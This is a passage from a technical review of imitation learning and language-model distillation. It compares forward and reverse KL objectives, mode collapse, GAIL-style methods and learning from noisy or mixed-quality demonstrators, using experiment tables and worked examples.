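|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 6 directions | 1,073 | 1,023 | −15 | −573 | 1,032 |
| Half-cheetah, forward and back | 222 | 1,533 | 484 | 84 | 1,686 |
| Humanoid, 6 directions | 5,996 | 5,458 | 1,334 | 2,286 | 6,207 |
| Walker, 6 speeds | 1,915 | 1,699 | 947 | 1,184 | 1,965 |

In a task where a robot arm had to reach various points, SOG-GAIL hit 97% of the targets the demonstrators had reached, compared with 19% for Wang and colleagues' method.

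The comparison may have put InfoGAIL at a disadvantage. The researchers pretrained all the adversarial policies with behavioral cloning, but InfoGAIL cannot infer codes from recordings, so they gave it random ones during this stage. That would teach a policy to ignore its code. They also did not test plain GAIL, so the results do not show how many modes it would have dropped.

SOG-GAIL's classifier does not see the code. Vahabpour and colleagues attribute the method's coverage to the cloning loss, which forces the policy to account for every recorded run. On most tasks, cloning alone scored slightly higher than cloning with the adversarial reward. The adversarial reward helped when the learner left familiar states. When the researchers changed the ant's direction mid-run, which no demonstrator had done, the ant trained by cloning alone often fell over, while the ant trained with the adversarial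 reward switched between all six directions.

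## Experiments that isolate the direction of the divergence

When GAIL beats behavior cloning on a benchmark, the cause could be a difference in the divergence, the states in which training compares the learner's policy with the expert's, the optimization method or the amount of practice in the environment. To attribute a result to the direction of the divergence, an experimenter has to hold the other factors fixed. Researchers first tried this in 2019 on toy problems and simulated robots, and later with language models.

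### Exact comparisons in two small problems

Ke and colleagues first removed estimation and optimization from the comparison. They chose problems small enough to list every policy in the class, computed each policy's exact divergence from the demonstrator, and picked the policy with the lowest divergence.

The first problem is a single decision among three actions. The demonstrator chooses actions $a$ and $b$ half the time each and never chooses $c$. The learner can always choose $a$, always choose $b$, or follow a blend that chooses $a$ and $b$ with probability $\varepsilon$ each and $c$ the rest of the time. In the main test $\varepsilon$ was 0.28, so the blend takes the undemonstrated action 44% of the time. The definitions give these values:

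| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a$, or always $b$ | infinite | **0.69** | 0.216 |
| Blend with $\varepsilon=0.28$ | **0.58** | infinite | **0.184** |

Reverse KL selects a policy with one mode, while forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence select the blend, as Ke and colleagues reported.

The choice depends on $\varepsilon$, which Ke and colleagues call control noise, although raising it makes the blend more like the demonstrator. Forward KL selects the blend at any $\varepsilon$ above zero, even if the blend chooses $c$ 98% of the time, because both alternatives have infinite divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is tied at $\varepsilon=0.25$ and selects a single mode below that. The main test used a value just above this threshold, and at 0.24 the Jensen-Shannon divergence would have selected a single mode instead. When Ke and colleagues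 varied $\varepsilon$, they also found that the Jensen-Shannon divergence fell between forward and reverse KL. Reverse KL selected one mode except at high $\varepsilon$, where the blend is nearly a copy of the demonstrator.

The second problem is a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the center. The demonstrator uses more than one route, and random noise disturbs the learner's moves, so no policy in the class matches the demonstrations exactly. Reverse KL again selected a policy that follows one route. The other two divergences selected a policy that interpolates between routes, which Ke and colleagues describe as unsafe.

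They then reintroduced estimation and optimization. When they estimated the divergences from samples, the estimates of forward KL and Jensen-Shannon were often well below the true values for the policies that looked best. This may be partly because samples of the learner's behavior never contain an action the learner has dropped, so the estimate misses the term that makes forward KL infinite. Policy-gradient training gave the same pattern as the exact comparison, with reverse KL settling on one mode and the other objectives interpolating. In the three-action problem, though, the policy had a single parameter, and no value of it could reproduce the demonstrator's even split.

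These tests confirm what the formulas imply for a learner that must either commit to one mode or compromise badly between several. They can't show how often a large network faces that choice.

### Simulated robots with one demonstrator each

Ke and colleagues also compared reverse KL with the Jensen-Shannon divergence on six simulated control tasks. Reverse KL reached a higher reward on three of them (Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah) and about the same reward on the others. But each task's demonstrations came from a reinforcement-learning policy with a single mode, so the comparison did not test how the objectives handle multiple modes. Both learners also received the true task reward, with a weight of 20%. The higher scores may therefore reflect how well each imitation signal worked alongside that reward.

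Ghasemipour and colleagues wanted to know why adversarial methods do so much better than behavioral cloning when demonstrations are scarce. One hypothesis was that these methods benefit from matching how often the demonstrator visits each state. The other was that they benefit from being mode-seeking, since a learner with little data may do better to imitate likely behavior well than to cover everything the demonstrator does.

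To separate the two, they compared cloning with AIRL, which uses reverse KL on the state-action distribution, and FAIRL, their forward-KL variant of AIRL. If mode-seeking were the cause, FAIRL should have done about as badly as cloning. They trained one demonstrator per task by reinforcement learning, recorded 4, 16 or 32 of its trajectories, and kept only every twentieth step. The table gives scores averaged over three random seeds, with the learner always taking its most likely action.

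| Trajectories | Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| 4 | AIRL | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| 4 | FAIRL | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| 32 | Cloning | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| 32 | AIRL | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| 32 | FAIRL | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| 32 | DAgger | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

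FAIRL did about as well as AIRL and far better than behavioral cloning. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that the advantage over cloning comes from matching the states the expert visits, and they call this evidence conclusive.

That is a little too strong, because FAIRL's policy updates do not follow the forward-KL gradient, which makes it an imperfect stand-in for forward KL. The DAgger row supports the conclusion more directly. DAgger uses the same forward KL between actions as cloning but applies it in states the learner has reached. It slightly outscored both adversarial methods on all four tasks, so forward KL between actions did not prevent a high score. However, DAgger had an advantage over cloning because the demonstrator labeled new states during training. All three successful methods also interacted with the environment during training, which cloning did not.

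Ghasemipour and colleagues say their results neither support nor refute the second hypothesis. Each task had one demonstrator policy, and they note that a real test would need demonstrators with several modes. The ranking of AIRL and FAIRL means little, because in their experience either can beat the other with enough tuning.

They also tested each learner by sampling from its policy instead of taking the most likely action. In all 12 combinations of task and data size, sampling lowered AIRL's score by a larger percentage than FAIRL's. On Hopper with 32 trajectories, AIRL fell from 3,425 to 2,524, while FAIRL fell only from 3,428 to 3,415. This conflicts with the usual view that reverse KL, which AIRL minimizes, produces narrower policies, since sampling should then have reduced AIRL's score less. Differences in tuning could explain the result, but it doesn't suggest that AIRL was the more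 predictable learner.

The 2019 experiments did not test realistic control tasks with several modes. Ke and colleagues tested several modes only in toy problems, and both groups' realistic control tasks used a single demonstrator policy.

### Varying the direction and the states separately

Language-model distillation allows a cleaner comparison because the teacher's probability for every possible next token is available in any state. An experimenter can therefore compute both directions of KL exactly, without a classifier.

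Zucchet and Linderman tested both directions of the divergence with two sources of states, using Qwen3 models. Off-policy students learned from solutions the teacher had written beforehand, and on-policy students learned from solutions they wrote themselves during training. The student had 0.6 billion parameters, and the teachers had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. The researchers ran each of the 12 combinations of direction, source and teacher with a single random seed, for 800 training steps on 32 math problems at a time.

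Their main result was that the direction of the divergence affected entropy two to three times as much as the source of the states. On-policy distillation usually combines the student's own states with reverse KL, so either could have caused its loss of variety. In these runs, reverse KL caused the loss, and training on the student's own states slightly raised entropy.

A student's entropy on its own text can change because its policy has changed or because it now reaches different states. To separate these causes, Zucchet and Linderman also measured entropy on a fixed set of teacher solutions. The direction of the divergence had the same effect on these solutions as on the student's own text, and reverse KL on the teacher's states gave the lowest entropy. This check matters because their main measure gives long solutions more weight, and weighting solutions equally could sometimes reverse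 the sign of a change on the student's own text.

The accuracy results are harder to interpret. During training, when the students sampled from their unaltered policies, forward KL reduced accuracy below that of the original student, while reverse KL slightly improved it. After training, Zucchet and Linderman tested all 12 students at a lower sampling temperature, which favors likely tokens. Every student then scored between 43.0% and 46.3% on a standard set of 500 math problems, compared with 42.9% for the original. Forward KL's apparent harm may therefore have come mostly from sampling unlikely tokens during long solutions, which an engineer can reduce after training by lowering the temperature. The researchers did not tune the runs for accuracy, so the scores cannot be used to rank the objectives.

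Zhao and colleagues had earlier tested the same four combinations, also at the lower temperature, and did find an accuracy advantage for reverse KL. They measured the average share of correct answers and the share of problems that a student solves at least once in three or five attempts. The table gives the average effect of each choice in percentage points.

| Change | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
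|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL instead of forward KL, training on 128 tokens | +3.68 | about equal |
| Reverse KL instead of forward KL, training on 4,096 tokens | +1.21 | lower |
| Student's states instead of teacher's, both lengths | +1.80 | +2.11 |
| Student's states instead of teacher's, training on 4,096 tokens | +3.55 | +2.95 |

Average accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once in five attempts can rank students differently. A student that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both measures. A student with a 40% chance of solving each problem averages 40%, but solves 92% of the problems at least once in five attempts. Reverse KL made students more reliable on problems they could already solve, but did not widen the range of problems they could solve. Training on the student's own states improved both measures.

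Reverse KL was also less stable in long training. With 4,096 tokens, the students' entropy fell close to zero and their answers often grew toward the maximum length. Zhao and colleagues then trained the distilled students further, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, a reverse-KL student that had trained on its own states fell from about 45% to 36% during this stage, while its forward-KL counterpart rose from about 40% to 45%. They attribute the difference to exploration, since a low-entropy student rarely tries anything new.

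### When reverse KL raises entropy too

Reverse-KL students tend to have lower entropy, but this is not guaranteed, unlike the higher average entropy of forward-KL students. Zucchet and Linderman found an exception in their single-layer toy model. Reverse KL lowered the student's entropy up to a point, but when there were too many contexts to fit, or when the teacher spread its probability over too many tokens, the student's entropy jumped above the teacher's.

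A diffuse teacher has this effect because reverse KL favors both actions with high probability under the teacher and high entropy in the student. If the teacher's distribution is nearly uniform, $\log P(a)$ is almost the same for every action, so the teacher term hardly depends on what the student does. The entropy term then dominates, and the student spreads out.

Limited capacity can have the same effect, as in the example of narrow and wide roads that look alike on camera. Every demonstrator passes on the left on narrow roads, and half do on wide roads. The learner needs one policy for both. If the two kinds of road are equally common, the best policy under reverse KL is proportional to the geometric mean of the demonstrators' two distributions. It always passes on the left, so its entropy is zero, compared with an average of 0.35 for the demonstrators. If instead 90% of demonstrators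 pass on the left on narrow roads and 90% pass on the right on wide ones, the best policy under reverse KL chooses each side half the time, as it does under forward KL. Its entropy is 0.69, about twice the demonstrators' 0.33. Reverse KL therefore leads the learner to commit when some action is acceptable in all the states it confuses, and to hedge when no such action exists.

For a teacher close to uniform, Zucchet and Linderman derive the size of the increase. If the student has $h$ input features for each of $n$ contexts, with $n>h$, and the vocabulary has $d$ tokens, then on average

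$$H(Q)-H(P)\approx\Big(1-\frac hn\Big)\big(\log d-H(P)\big).$$

With their default of 128 features, 2,048 contexts and 64 tokens, a teacher with an entropy of 4.00 nats would produce a student with an entropy of about 4.15, close to the maximum of 4.16. The same formula holds for forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon family, because all these divergences reduce to the same quadratic near the uniform distribution.

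Zucchet and Linderman saw no average increase under reverse KL in their language-model runs, although they expect increases in some individual contexts. These exceptions matter more for human data, because pooling many people makes the target more diffuse. But if demonstrators split between two sharp modes and avoid everything else, the target is still far from uniform, and reverse KL can still favor one mode.

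They also tested divergences between forward and reverse KL, using a Jensen-Shannon divergence with an adjustable weight. Early in training, the toy model's entropy fell smoothly as the weight moved from forward toward reverse KL, but at convergence it dropped abruptly at one weight. They looked for the same drop in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that sees extra information, such as a correct solution. Of five settings, only pure forward KL ended with more entropy than it started with, and the largest gap was between it and the next setting, a quarter of the way to reverse KL. If this holds more widely, a small share of reverse KL could remove much of forward KL's spread. The evidence is thin because each setting was run only once and the teacher changes along with its student.

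### Forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain

A single direction need not apply to every token. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) keep reverse KL throughout and add forward KL in states where the teacher's entropy exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{loss}=\text{reverse-KL loss}+\alpha\,\mathbf 1\big[H(P(\cdot\mid s))>\tau\big]\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

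With $\tau=0.8$ nats and $\alpha=1$, the second term applies to roughly 15–20% of tokens. The idea is that there is little to cover when the teacher is confident, but several continuations may work when it is uncertain.

They motivate this with two observations. First, 18.5% of the tokens in an 8-billion-parameter teacher's answers had an entropy of at least 1.0, compared with 6.8% in a reverse-KL student's answers. Each model wrote its own answers, so the gap reflects differences in the states they visited as well as in their policies.

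The second observation comes from a toy problem with 80 options, in which reverse KL seemed not to settle when the teacher was uncertain. The student's most probable option changed 84 times during training, compared with 7 times for a confident teacher. But the design of the toy problem may be responsible. The student could sample only its ten most probable options, whose probabilities summed to one. Even the best ten options would typically hold only about half of the uncertain teacher's probability, so the student's probabilities were always too high on average. Each update therefore tended to lower the score of the option just sampled, until another took its place. For the confident teacher, ten options could hold about 95% of the probability, so the problem nearly disappeared. An exact reverse-KL gradient has no such drift, because it compares each option with the average.

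The language-model results are better evidence. On six math benchmarks, adding forward KL in uncertain states raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 percentage points for students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, respectively. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

Using the 1.7-billion-parameter student, Jin and colleagues also compared the two pure directions of the divergence, both on the student's own states. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then the share of problems solved at least once.

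| Objective | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL only | 67.2 / 85.0 | 38.4 / 67.5 | 9.2 / 23.3 | 5.0 / 13.3 |
| Reverse KL only | 67.8 / 84.8 | 39.1 / 70.0 | 8.3 / 20.0 | 6.3 / 16.7 |
| Reverse, plus forward at random tokens | 67.3 / 84.8 | 36.9 / 67.5 | 7.9 / 20.0 | 5.4 / 13.3 |
| Reverse, plus forward at all tokens | 67.6 / 86.2 | 39.4 / 75.0 | 8.8 / 23.3 | 5.0 / 20.0 |
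| Reverse, plus forward where the teacher is uncertain | 68.7 / 87.6 | 41.9 / 75.0 | 10.4 / 23.3 | 5.8 / 16.7 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that reverse KL generally outperforms forward KL, but their comparison gives little reason to prefer either one. The number of problems solved at least once differs by one on each of the four benchmarks, and each direction leads on two. The evidence on where to add forward KL is clearer. Adding it where the teacher was uncertain beat adding it at a random 20% of tokens on all eight measures.

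Another control separates the effect of entropy from that of coverage. Jin and colleagues trained a student with reverse KL and an entropy bonus, which kept its entropy at about the same level as their method did. Where the teacher was uncertain, this student spread its probability over the wrong tokens, so its forward KL from the teacher was higher than that of the student trained with their method. It also solved fewer problems on most measures.

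### Choices hidden under the name reverse KL

The wider literature has no consensus on which direction is best. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) separates the source of the states from the divergence, as the crossed experiments do, but shows that two methods can have the same state source and divergence and still train differently.

A less visible difference between implementations is how many of the teacher's probabilities enter the loss. Zucchet and Linderman used the whole vocabulary, as did Zhao and colleagues. Many other implementations, including the reverse-KL loss of Jin and colleagues, use only the teacher's probability for the token the student sampled. If the teacher disfavors that token, the update makes it less likely but does not indicate what should replace it. Song and Zheng point out that a token the teacher prefers but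 the student almost never samples then gets little direct correction. Some of the loss of variety attributed to reverse KL may therefore come from using only the sampled token.

Methods also differ in whether they credit a token for its effect on later states. The crossed experiments left this credit out, so they test reverse KL one step at a time. According to Song and Zheng, γOPD restores it with an adjustable discount. In one test of γOPD, full credit made entropy collapse rapidly, and partial credit worked better. MiniLLM, an earlier method that minimizes reverse KL over whole responses, needed safeguards such as a length correction. Without them, the loss could keep falling while the student learned to write short, repetitive or meaningless answers.

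A lower reverse KL also does not guarantee a better student. Song and Zheng give a theoretical counterexample where the teacher earns more reward than the student, yet an idealized reverse-KL step toward the teacher lowers the student's reward. Training on the student's own states is not always best either. Two methods that adapt stored solutions to the student in advance did better than the on-policy training their developers compared them with.

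Some researchers now choose the direction separately for each problem. One method in the survey uses forward KL on problems that only the teacher can solve, uses reverse KL on problems that the student can also solve but less reliably, and does not train on the rest. This makes sense if forward KL is better for teaching a student behavior it never produces and reverse KL is better for refining behavior it already produces. The survey warns that sorting problems based on only a few initial attempts can put some in the wrong group.

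### From one teacher to many demonstrators

The algebra of these experiments also applies to human data, including the result that the direction of the divergence matters only where the learner fails to match its demonstrators. A varied group of people is probably harder to match than a single network from the student's own model family, so the direction could matter more with human data than in distillation.

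These exact measurements cannot be made on human data, because recordings of people do not include the probabilities of the actions they did not take. Zucchet and Linderman note that ordinary pretraining on text cannot use reverse KL for the same reason. An experiment on human data would have to estimate the missing probabilities, and errors in those estimates would be confounded with the effect of the divergence's direction.

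Distillation also relies on a teacher that can respond in any state the student reaches. Human teachers would have to continue the student's half-finished and possibly bad attempts. With a pool of demonstrators, the answer would also depend on whom the engineer asked, and the recordings contain no pooled answer for a state that no demonstrator reached. Even model teachers have trouble continuing a student's work. Song and Zheng cite a finding that a teacher's accuracy in finishing math solutions declines as the student's part gets longer.

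The measures used in distillation also don't show whether a learner has kept every group of demonstrators. Suppose 80% of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and 20% on the right. A learner that passes on the left 80% of the time and crashes 20% of the time has the same entropy as the drivers, although it has lost one mode and added a behavior that no driver showed. Math benchmarks count only correct answers, so a student could lose a valid style of solution without any change in its score, and it gets no credit for reproducing the teacher's mistakes. When the demonstrators are human, an engineer may care a great deal about which styles and mistakes the learner keeps.

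Research on distilling several teachers into one student comes closer, but it usually addresses how to choose which specialist teacher the student should learn from. A student that learns math from one model and programming from another does not have to fit two demonstrators that act differently in the same state.

Researchers could still run the missing experiment with language models. They could use several models with deliberately different habits as the demonstrators and pool their text. Each model's share of the data, combined with the probabilities it assigns to the text so far and to the next token, gives the exact pooled distribution. Researchers could then compute both directions of KL exactly between the student and the pooled demonstrators, and check which demonstrators the student still imitates.

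## Which demonstrators a mode-seeking learner keeps

Behavior cloning reproduces reckless drivers in proportion to their share of the data. A mode-seeking learner drops some of its demonstrators, but not necessarily the reckless ones, because reverse KL has no term for the quality of a behavior. Any filtering by quality has to come from something else.

### The cost of imitating one demonstrator

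The price of keeping one component of a mixture and dropping the rest applies to demonstrators too. If demonstrator $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the data and no two demonstrators ever behave alike, the pooled distribution $P$ equals $w_iP_i$ wherever $P_i$ is positive, so an exact copy of demonstrator $i$ costs

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_i\|P)=\sum_x P_i(x)\log\frac{P_i(x)}{w_iP_i(x)}=-\log w_i .$$

A learner that can copy only one group of demonstrators does best by copying the most common one, because the loss depends on how much of the data each group supplies and not on how good its demonstrations are. If careless drivers supply 70% of the data and careful drivers 30%, copying the careless drivers gives a loss of 0.36 nats and copying the careful drivers gives a loss of 1.20, so the learner copies the careless drivers. If the shares were reversed, it would copy the careful drivers.

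Each group's share of the data also depends on whether the engineer counts trips or state-action pairs. Suppose careful drivers make 30% of the trips and careless drivers make the rest, but the careful drivers take three times as long per trip. The careful drivers then supply 56% of the recorded state-action pairs. An objective favors the careless drivers if it compares whole trips, but the careful ones if it gives every recorded pair equal weight.

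Imperfect copying increases the loss, so a mode-seeking learner may keep a minority of the demonstrators if the policy class can represent them better than the majority. In the 70/30 example, the loss from imperfect copying must be lower for the careful drivers than for the majority by more than $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 nats.

Consistency can provide that advantage. Suppose careful drivers take a junction at about 20 km/h with a standard deviation of 2, and careless drivers take it at about 60 km/h with a standard deviation of 6. The learner is a Gaussian with its standard deviation fixed at 1 km/h. Its total loss is 1.52 nats if it copies the careful drivers and 1.66 if it copies the careless ones, so it copies the careful drivers even though they are the minority. A narrow policy favors the tallest peak in the data, even if another peak contains more of the data. If the learner's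 standard deviation were 6 km/h, it would fit the careless drivers exactly and the careful ones badly, so it would copy the careless drivers instead.

### A policy class that can represent everyone

The learner has to choose between the groups only because it cannot copy both. If its policy class contains the whole mixture, a learner that fully minimizes either direction of KL will drive carelessly 70% of the time. Switching to a larger network may therefore undo any filtering by reverse KL and bring back the careless driving.

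Training can still drop a group that the policy class could represent. The evidence comes from variational inference, which fits a distribution to a target whose density can be computed up to a constant. In *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to a target of the same form. Reverse KL has a unique minimum there, at the full target. But when the modes were far apart, gradient training often lost one, either because both of the learner's components moved to the same mode or because one component's weight fell to almost zero. A normalizing flow, a more flexible neural model, kept both modes when each was 2.5 standard deviations from the center but lost one at 3.1.

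Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026), in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, used a target with an 80/20 split between two modes in 512 dimensions. Both of the learner's components ended on one mode, even when they started wide enough to overlap both modes. In this test the components had to have equal weights, so reverse KL was the same, $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$ nats, whether they split between the modes or both settled on the larger one. The same pattern appeared when the weights were trainable, which is more telling because covering both modes would then have reduced reverse KL to zero. Annealing, which starts from a flattened version of the target and slowly restores its peaks, prevented the collapse if the schedule was slow enough.

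Which group a learner keeps after such a collapse depends partly on where training starts, as in Minka's example with a local minimum at each mode. Once the learner has settled on group $i$, the sizes of the groups no longer affect it, because $\log P$ equals $\log P_i+\log w_i$ inside that group's region and the constant $\log w_i$ has no effect on the gradient. A learner that starts among the careful drivers therefore gets no signal that the careless ones are more common. A learner that starts at random may end up with either group, but an engineer who already knew a few good drivers could steer it toward the careful group by starting from a clone of them.

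### When good actions agree and errors scatter

Real demonstrators' behavior overlaps, and imitating the shared part gives a mode-seeking learner a lower loss. Suppose ten people supply equal amounts of data, and each takes a common route half the time and a private shortcut the other half. Copying any one person gives a reverse KL divergence of $\tfrac12\log 10$, or 1.15 nats, while always taking the common route gives $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The learner therefore does better by keeping only the behavior that everyone shares.

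If the common route is the good one and the shortcuts are mistakes, mode-seeking improves on every demonstrator. It filters for quality under the assumption that good actions are alike and errors vary. The good behavior can be in the minority. If 30% of drivers are careful in the same way and the other 70% are careless in seven equally common ways, copying the careful drivers gives a loss of 1.20 nats, while copying any one careless group gives a loss of 2.30 nats.

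*Transcendence* (2024) studies chess models trained on games by human players of limited skill. A model can outplay those players when it samples at low temperature, because this acts as a majority vote that removes errors the players don't share. The paper proves a version of this result for a single player who makes mistakes uniformly at random, and finds that with many players the vote works only if the data are diverse.

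Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, build a similar vote into training. They first clone the demonstrations as usual. They then train a new policy on the same data, weighting each recorded action by the probability that the old policy gives it, and repeat:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim P}\big[\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

If the policy class can represent any distribution over a finite list of actions, the best new policy in each round is proportional to $P(a\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$. The first round gives $P$, the second gives a policy proportional to $P^2$, and the fifth gives one proportional to $P^5$, which is the same as sampling an exact clone at a temperature of 0.2. Each round is ordinary weighted cloning, and repeating the weighting sharpens the policy. Sasaki and Yamashina, however, attribute the mode-seeking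 partly to forward KL itself.

The table shows five rounds applied to a state with ten possible actions, one of which is right. When demonstrators err, they either pick one of the ten at random or always take the same wrong action.

| Errors | Error rate | Right action after cloning | Right action after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 40% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| Scattered | 80% | 28% | 98% |
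| All the same | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| All the same | 80% | 20% | 0.1% |

A mode-seeking learner recovers the right action even when demonstrators err most of the time, as long as their errors are scattered across different wrong actions. If demonstrators tend to make the same error, the learner amplifies either that error or the right action, whichever is more common.

### Tests on noisy demonstrations

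Sasaki and Yamashina tested the method on four simulated control tasks. The expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning that made an error at each step with a fixed probability of up to 50%. The method used five rounds and averaged five policies in each. The table gives results with 50,000 state-action pairs and random errors, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

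| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one policy | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Cloning, five policies | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Reweighting, one policy | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Reweighting, five policies | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

Reweighting helped on every task, with or without averaging, but much of the gain came from averaging. On Ant, averaging helped more than reweighting did.

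In another test, the demonstrations contained uniformly random errors at rates from 5% to 100%, so more than half of the steps were errors. Reweighting still matched the expert on all three tasks in this comparison, scoring between 1.00 and 1.09. GAIL, trained on the same data, scored 0.11 on HalfCheetah and almost zero on the other two. Any mode-seeking tendency GAIL has did not filter out the errors here.

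Results were worse when every error was the same action, a command of zero. The expert still chose at least half of the actions in these recordings, but its actions varied, and Sasaki and Yamashina suggest that the main peak of the data may therefore have been at zero. As in the junction example, a mode-seeking learner would then fit the tall, narrow peak, which here came from the errors rather than the expert.

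Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) found less benefit in a later comparison, *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*. They added Gaussian noise to 20% of the states and, independently, 20% of the actions (40% for the robot hand). Their own method selects the half of the data that looks most typical, trains diffusion models on it, and uses them to repair much of the rest. The first three columns are success rates and the last is total reward.

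| Method, five policies each | Pick up object | Push object | Rotate block in hand | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 51% | 72% | 51% | 5,171 |
| Sasaki and Yamashina's reweighting | 53% | 71% | 55% | 5,145 |
| Filtering and repair | 92% | 82% | 55% | 6,168 |

Reweighting performed about as well as averaging five clones, and on the two arm tasks its results varied much more between runs. Chen and colleagues attribute this instability to weights that the method learns from noisy samples early in training. Their test also corrupted the states, which Sasaki and Yamashina had left intact. Choosing the most common action for a state does not correct a recording that pairs a good action with the wrong state.

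### Shared habits and rare techniques

People often make the same mistakes. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, distinguish random slips by everyday teachers from suboptimal examples such as overshooting the goal. If most teachers overshoot in the same direction, the overshoot is the mode. If 70% of drivers roll through a stop sign at 10 km/h and the rest stop, a mode-seeking learner will roll through it every time, whereas a behavior clone would stop 30% of the time.

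Chen and colleagues measured how much shared errors affect ordinary cloning. When the noise averaged zero, cloning succeeded in 44% of trials on a task of picking up an object. Adding the same offset of 0.4 to every corrupted sample reduced success to 9%. When the noise instead had peaks at plus and minus 0.4, success was 45%. A shared offset shifts the average because there are no errors in the opposite direction to cancel it.

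*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested demonstrators whose shared mistakes came from a whole policy. Each of the six simulated demonstrators drew state-action pairs from a fully trained policy and from an early, much worse version of it. In one test, half of the pooled data came from the trained policy, with the share for individual demonstrators ranging from 10% to 90%. In the other, only a tenth of the pooled data did. The early policy earned a reward of 1,266 on Ant and 554 on Walker, while the trained policy earned 6,766 and 5,639.

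| Method | Ant, half good | Ant, a tenth good | Walker, half good | Walker, a tenth good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1,342 | 1,473 | 308 | 437 |
| GAIL | 1,387 | 1,440 | 949 | 738 |
| GAIL on good data only | 5,660 | 5,542 | 3,703 | 3,533 |
| LEOS-IL, their method | 6,085 | 5,932 | 3,959 | 2,962 |

When half of the data are good, a learner has no reason to prefer either source based on frequency, yet GAIL and behavioral cloning scored close to the bad source, an early policy. These scores do not prove that the learners copied that policy, since switching between two ways of walking could also make a robot fall. A method that assumes most of the data are good scored only 102 on Ant.

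LEOS-IL uses a record of who provided each demonstration, which pooling discards, to train a classifier that tells the demonstrators apart. Because the demonstrators mix the same two sources in different proportions, the classifier's output shows which state-action pairs come from the same source, but not which source is the good one. To determine that, Pan, Lu and colleagues ask an expert to check five pairs, though they found that one was enough. The expert provides a judgment of quality that the recordings lack, as a reward or human preferences would.

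The opposite problem arises when expertise is rare. If 2% of drivers know how to steer out of a skid and everyone else brakes in the same way, copying the experts gives a loss of 3.9 nats, while copying the others gives a loss of 0.02 nats. Because the correct action is an outlier, a method that favors agreement will treat it as noise.

An action can also be rare because a task needs it only briefly. Chen and colleagues point out that most recorded steps in a grasping task move the arm, while the grasp is rare but essential. Their filter therefore compares each sample with its nearest neighbors, so a small cluster of similar grasps can pass. The filter still needs a generous threshold. Success on the picking task was 91% when the filter treated the most typical half of the data as reliable, 33% when it did so for 40%, and 3% for 30%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to lost coverage,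 but the experiment does not show whether the missing grasps caused it.

### Variety of style, skill and aim

How much a learner loses by dropping a mode depends on why the demonstrators differed. Sometimes they differ only in style, as when half pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Either mode completes the task, so dropping one does little harm and makes the learner easier to predict. The main loss is that the learner has no alternative if something blocks the remaining route. Ke and colleagues use this kind of example to argue for reverse KL, and limit their argument to tasks where "the dominant mode is desirable".

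When demonstrators differ in skill, a learner does better if it drops the poor drivers rather than the good ones, but reverse KL does not account for skill. Poor demonstrations may still be useful, since they can show what happens in states that experts avoid. When half the data was good, LEOS-IL scored slightly higher on three of four tasks than GAIL trained on only the good data. Pan, Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to LEOS-IL's use of the poor data. This is weak evidence, because the margins were small and the two methods differ in other ways.

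Demonstrators may also want different things. Suppose 70% of couriers leave parcels at the door and 30% take them to a neighbor, because their customers asked for that. If the recorded state includes the request, a learner can serve both groups of customers. If it doesn't, a mode-seeking learner leaves every parcel at the door and fails all the customers who asked for a neighbor. Cloning doesn't solve this either, since the clone takes a random 30% of parcels to a neighbor. But an engineer who notices those deliveries can look for the reason some couriers made them and add it to the state.

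## Combining coverage with later selection

A mode-seeking objective selects behavior by how common and consistent it is. To select by quality, an engineer can first train a learner that covers all the demonstrators, then narrow it using a reward. A simpler approach is to use a single objective that penalizes the learner both for leaving out demonstrated behavior and for producing behavior that no demonstrator showed.

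### Penalizing both errors at once

Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza (2018), in *R2P2*, forecast the path a car will take. A good forecaster should include every path the driver might choose, but few of its samples should run into obstacles. Their objective, a symmetrized cross-entropy, has one term for each requirement:

$$H(P,Q)+\beta H(Q,\tilde P)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\log Q(x)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log\tilde P(x)].$$

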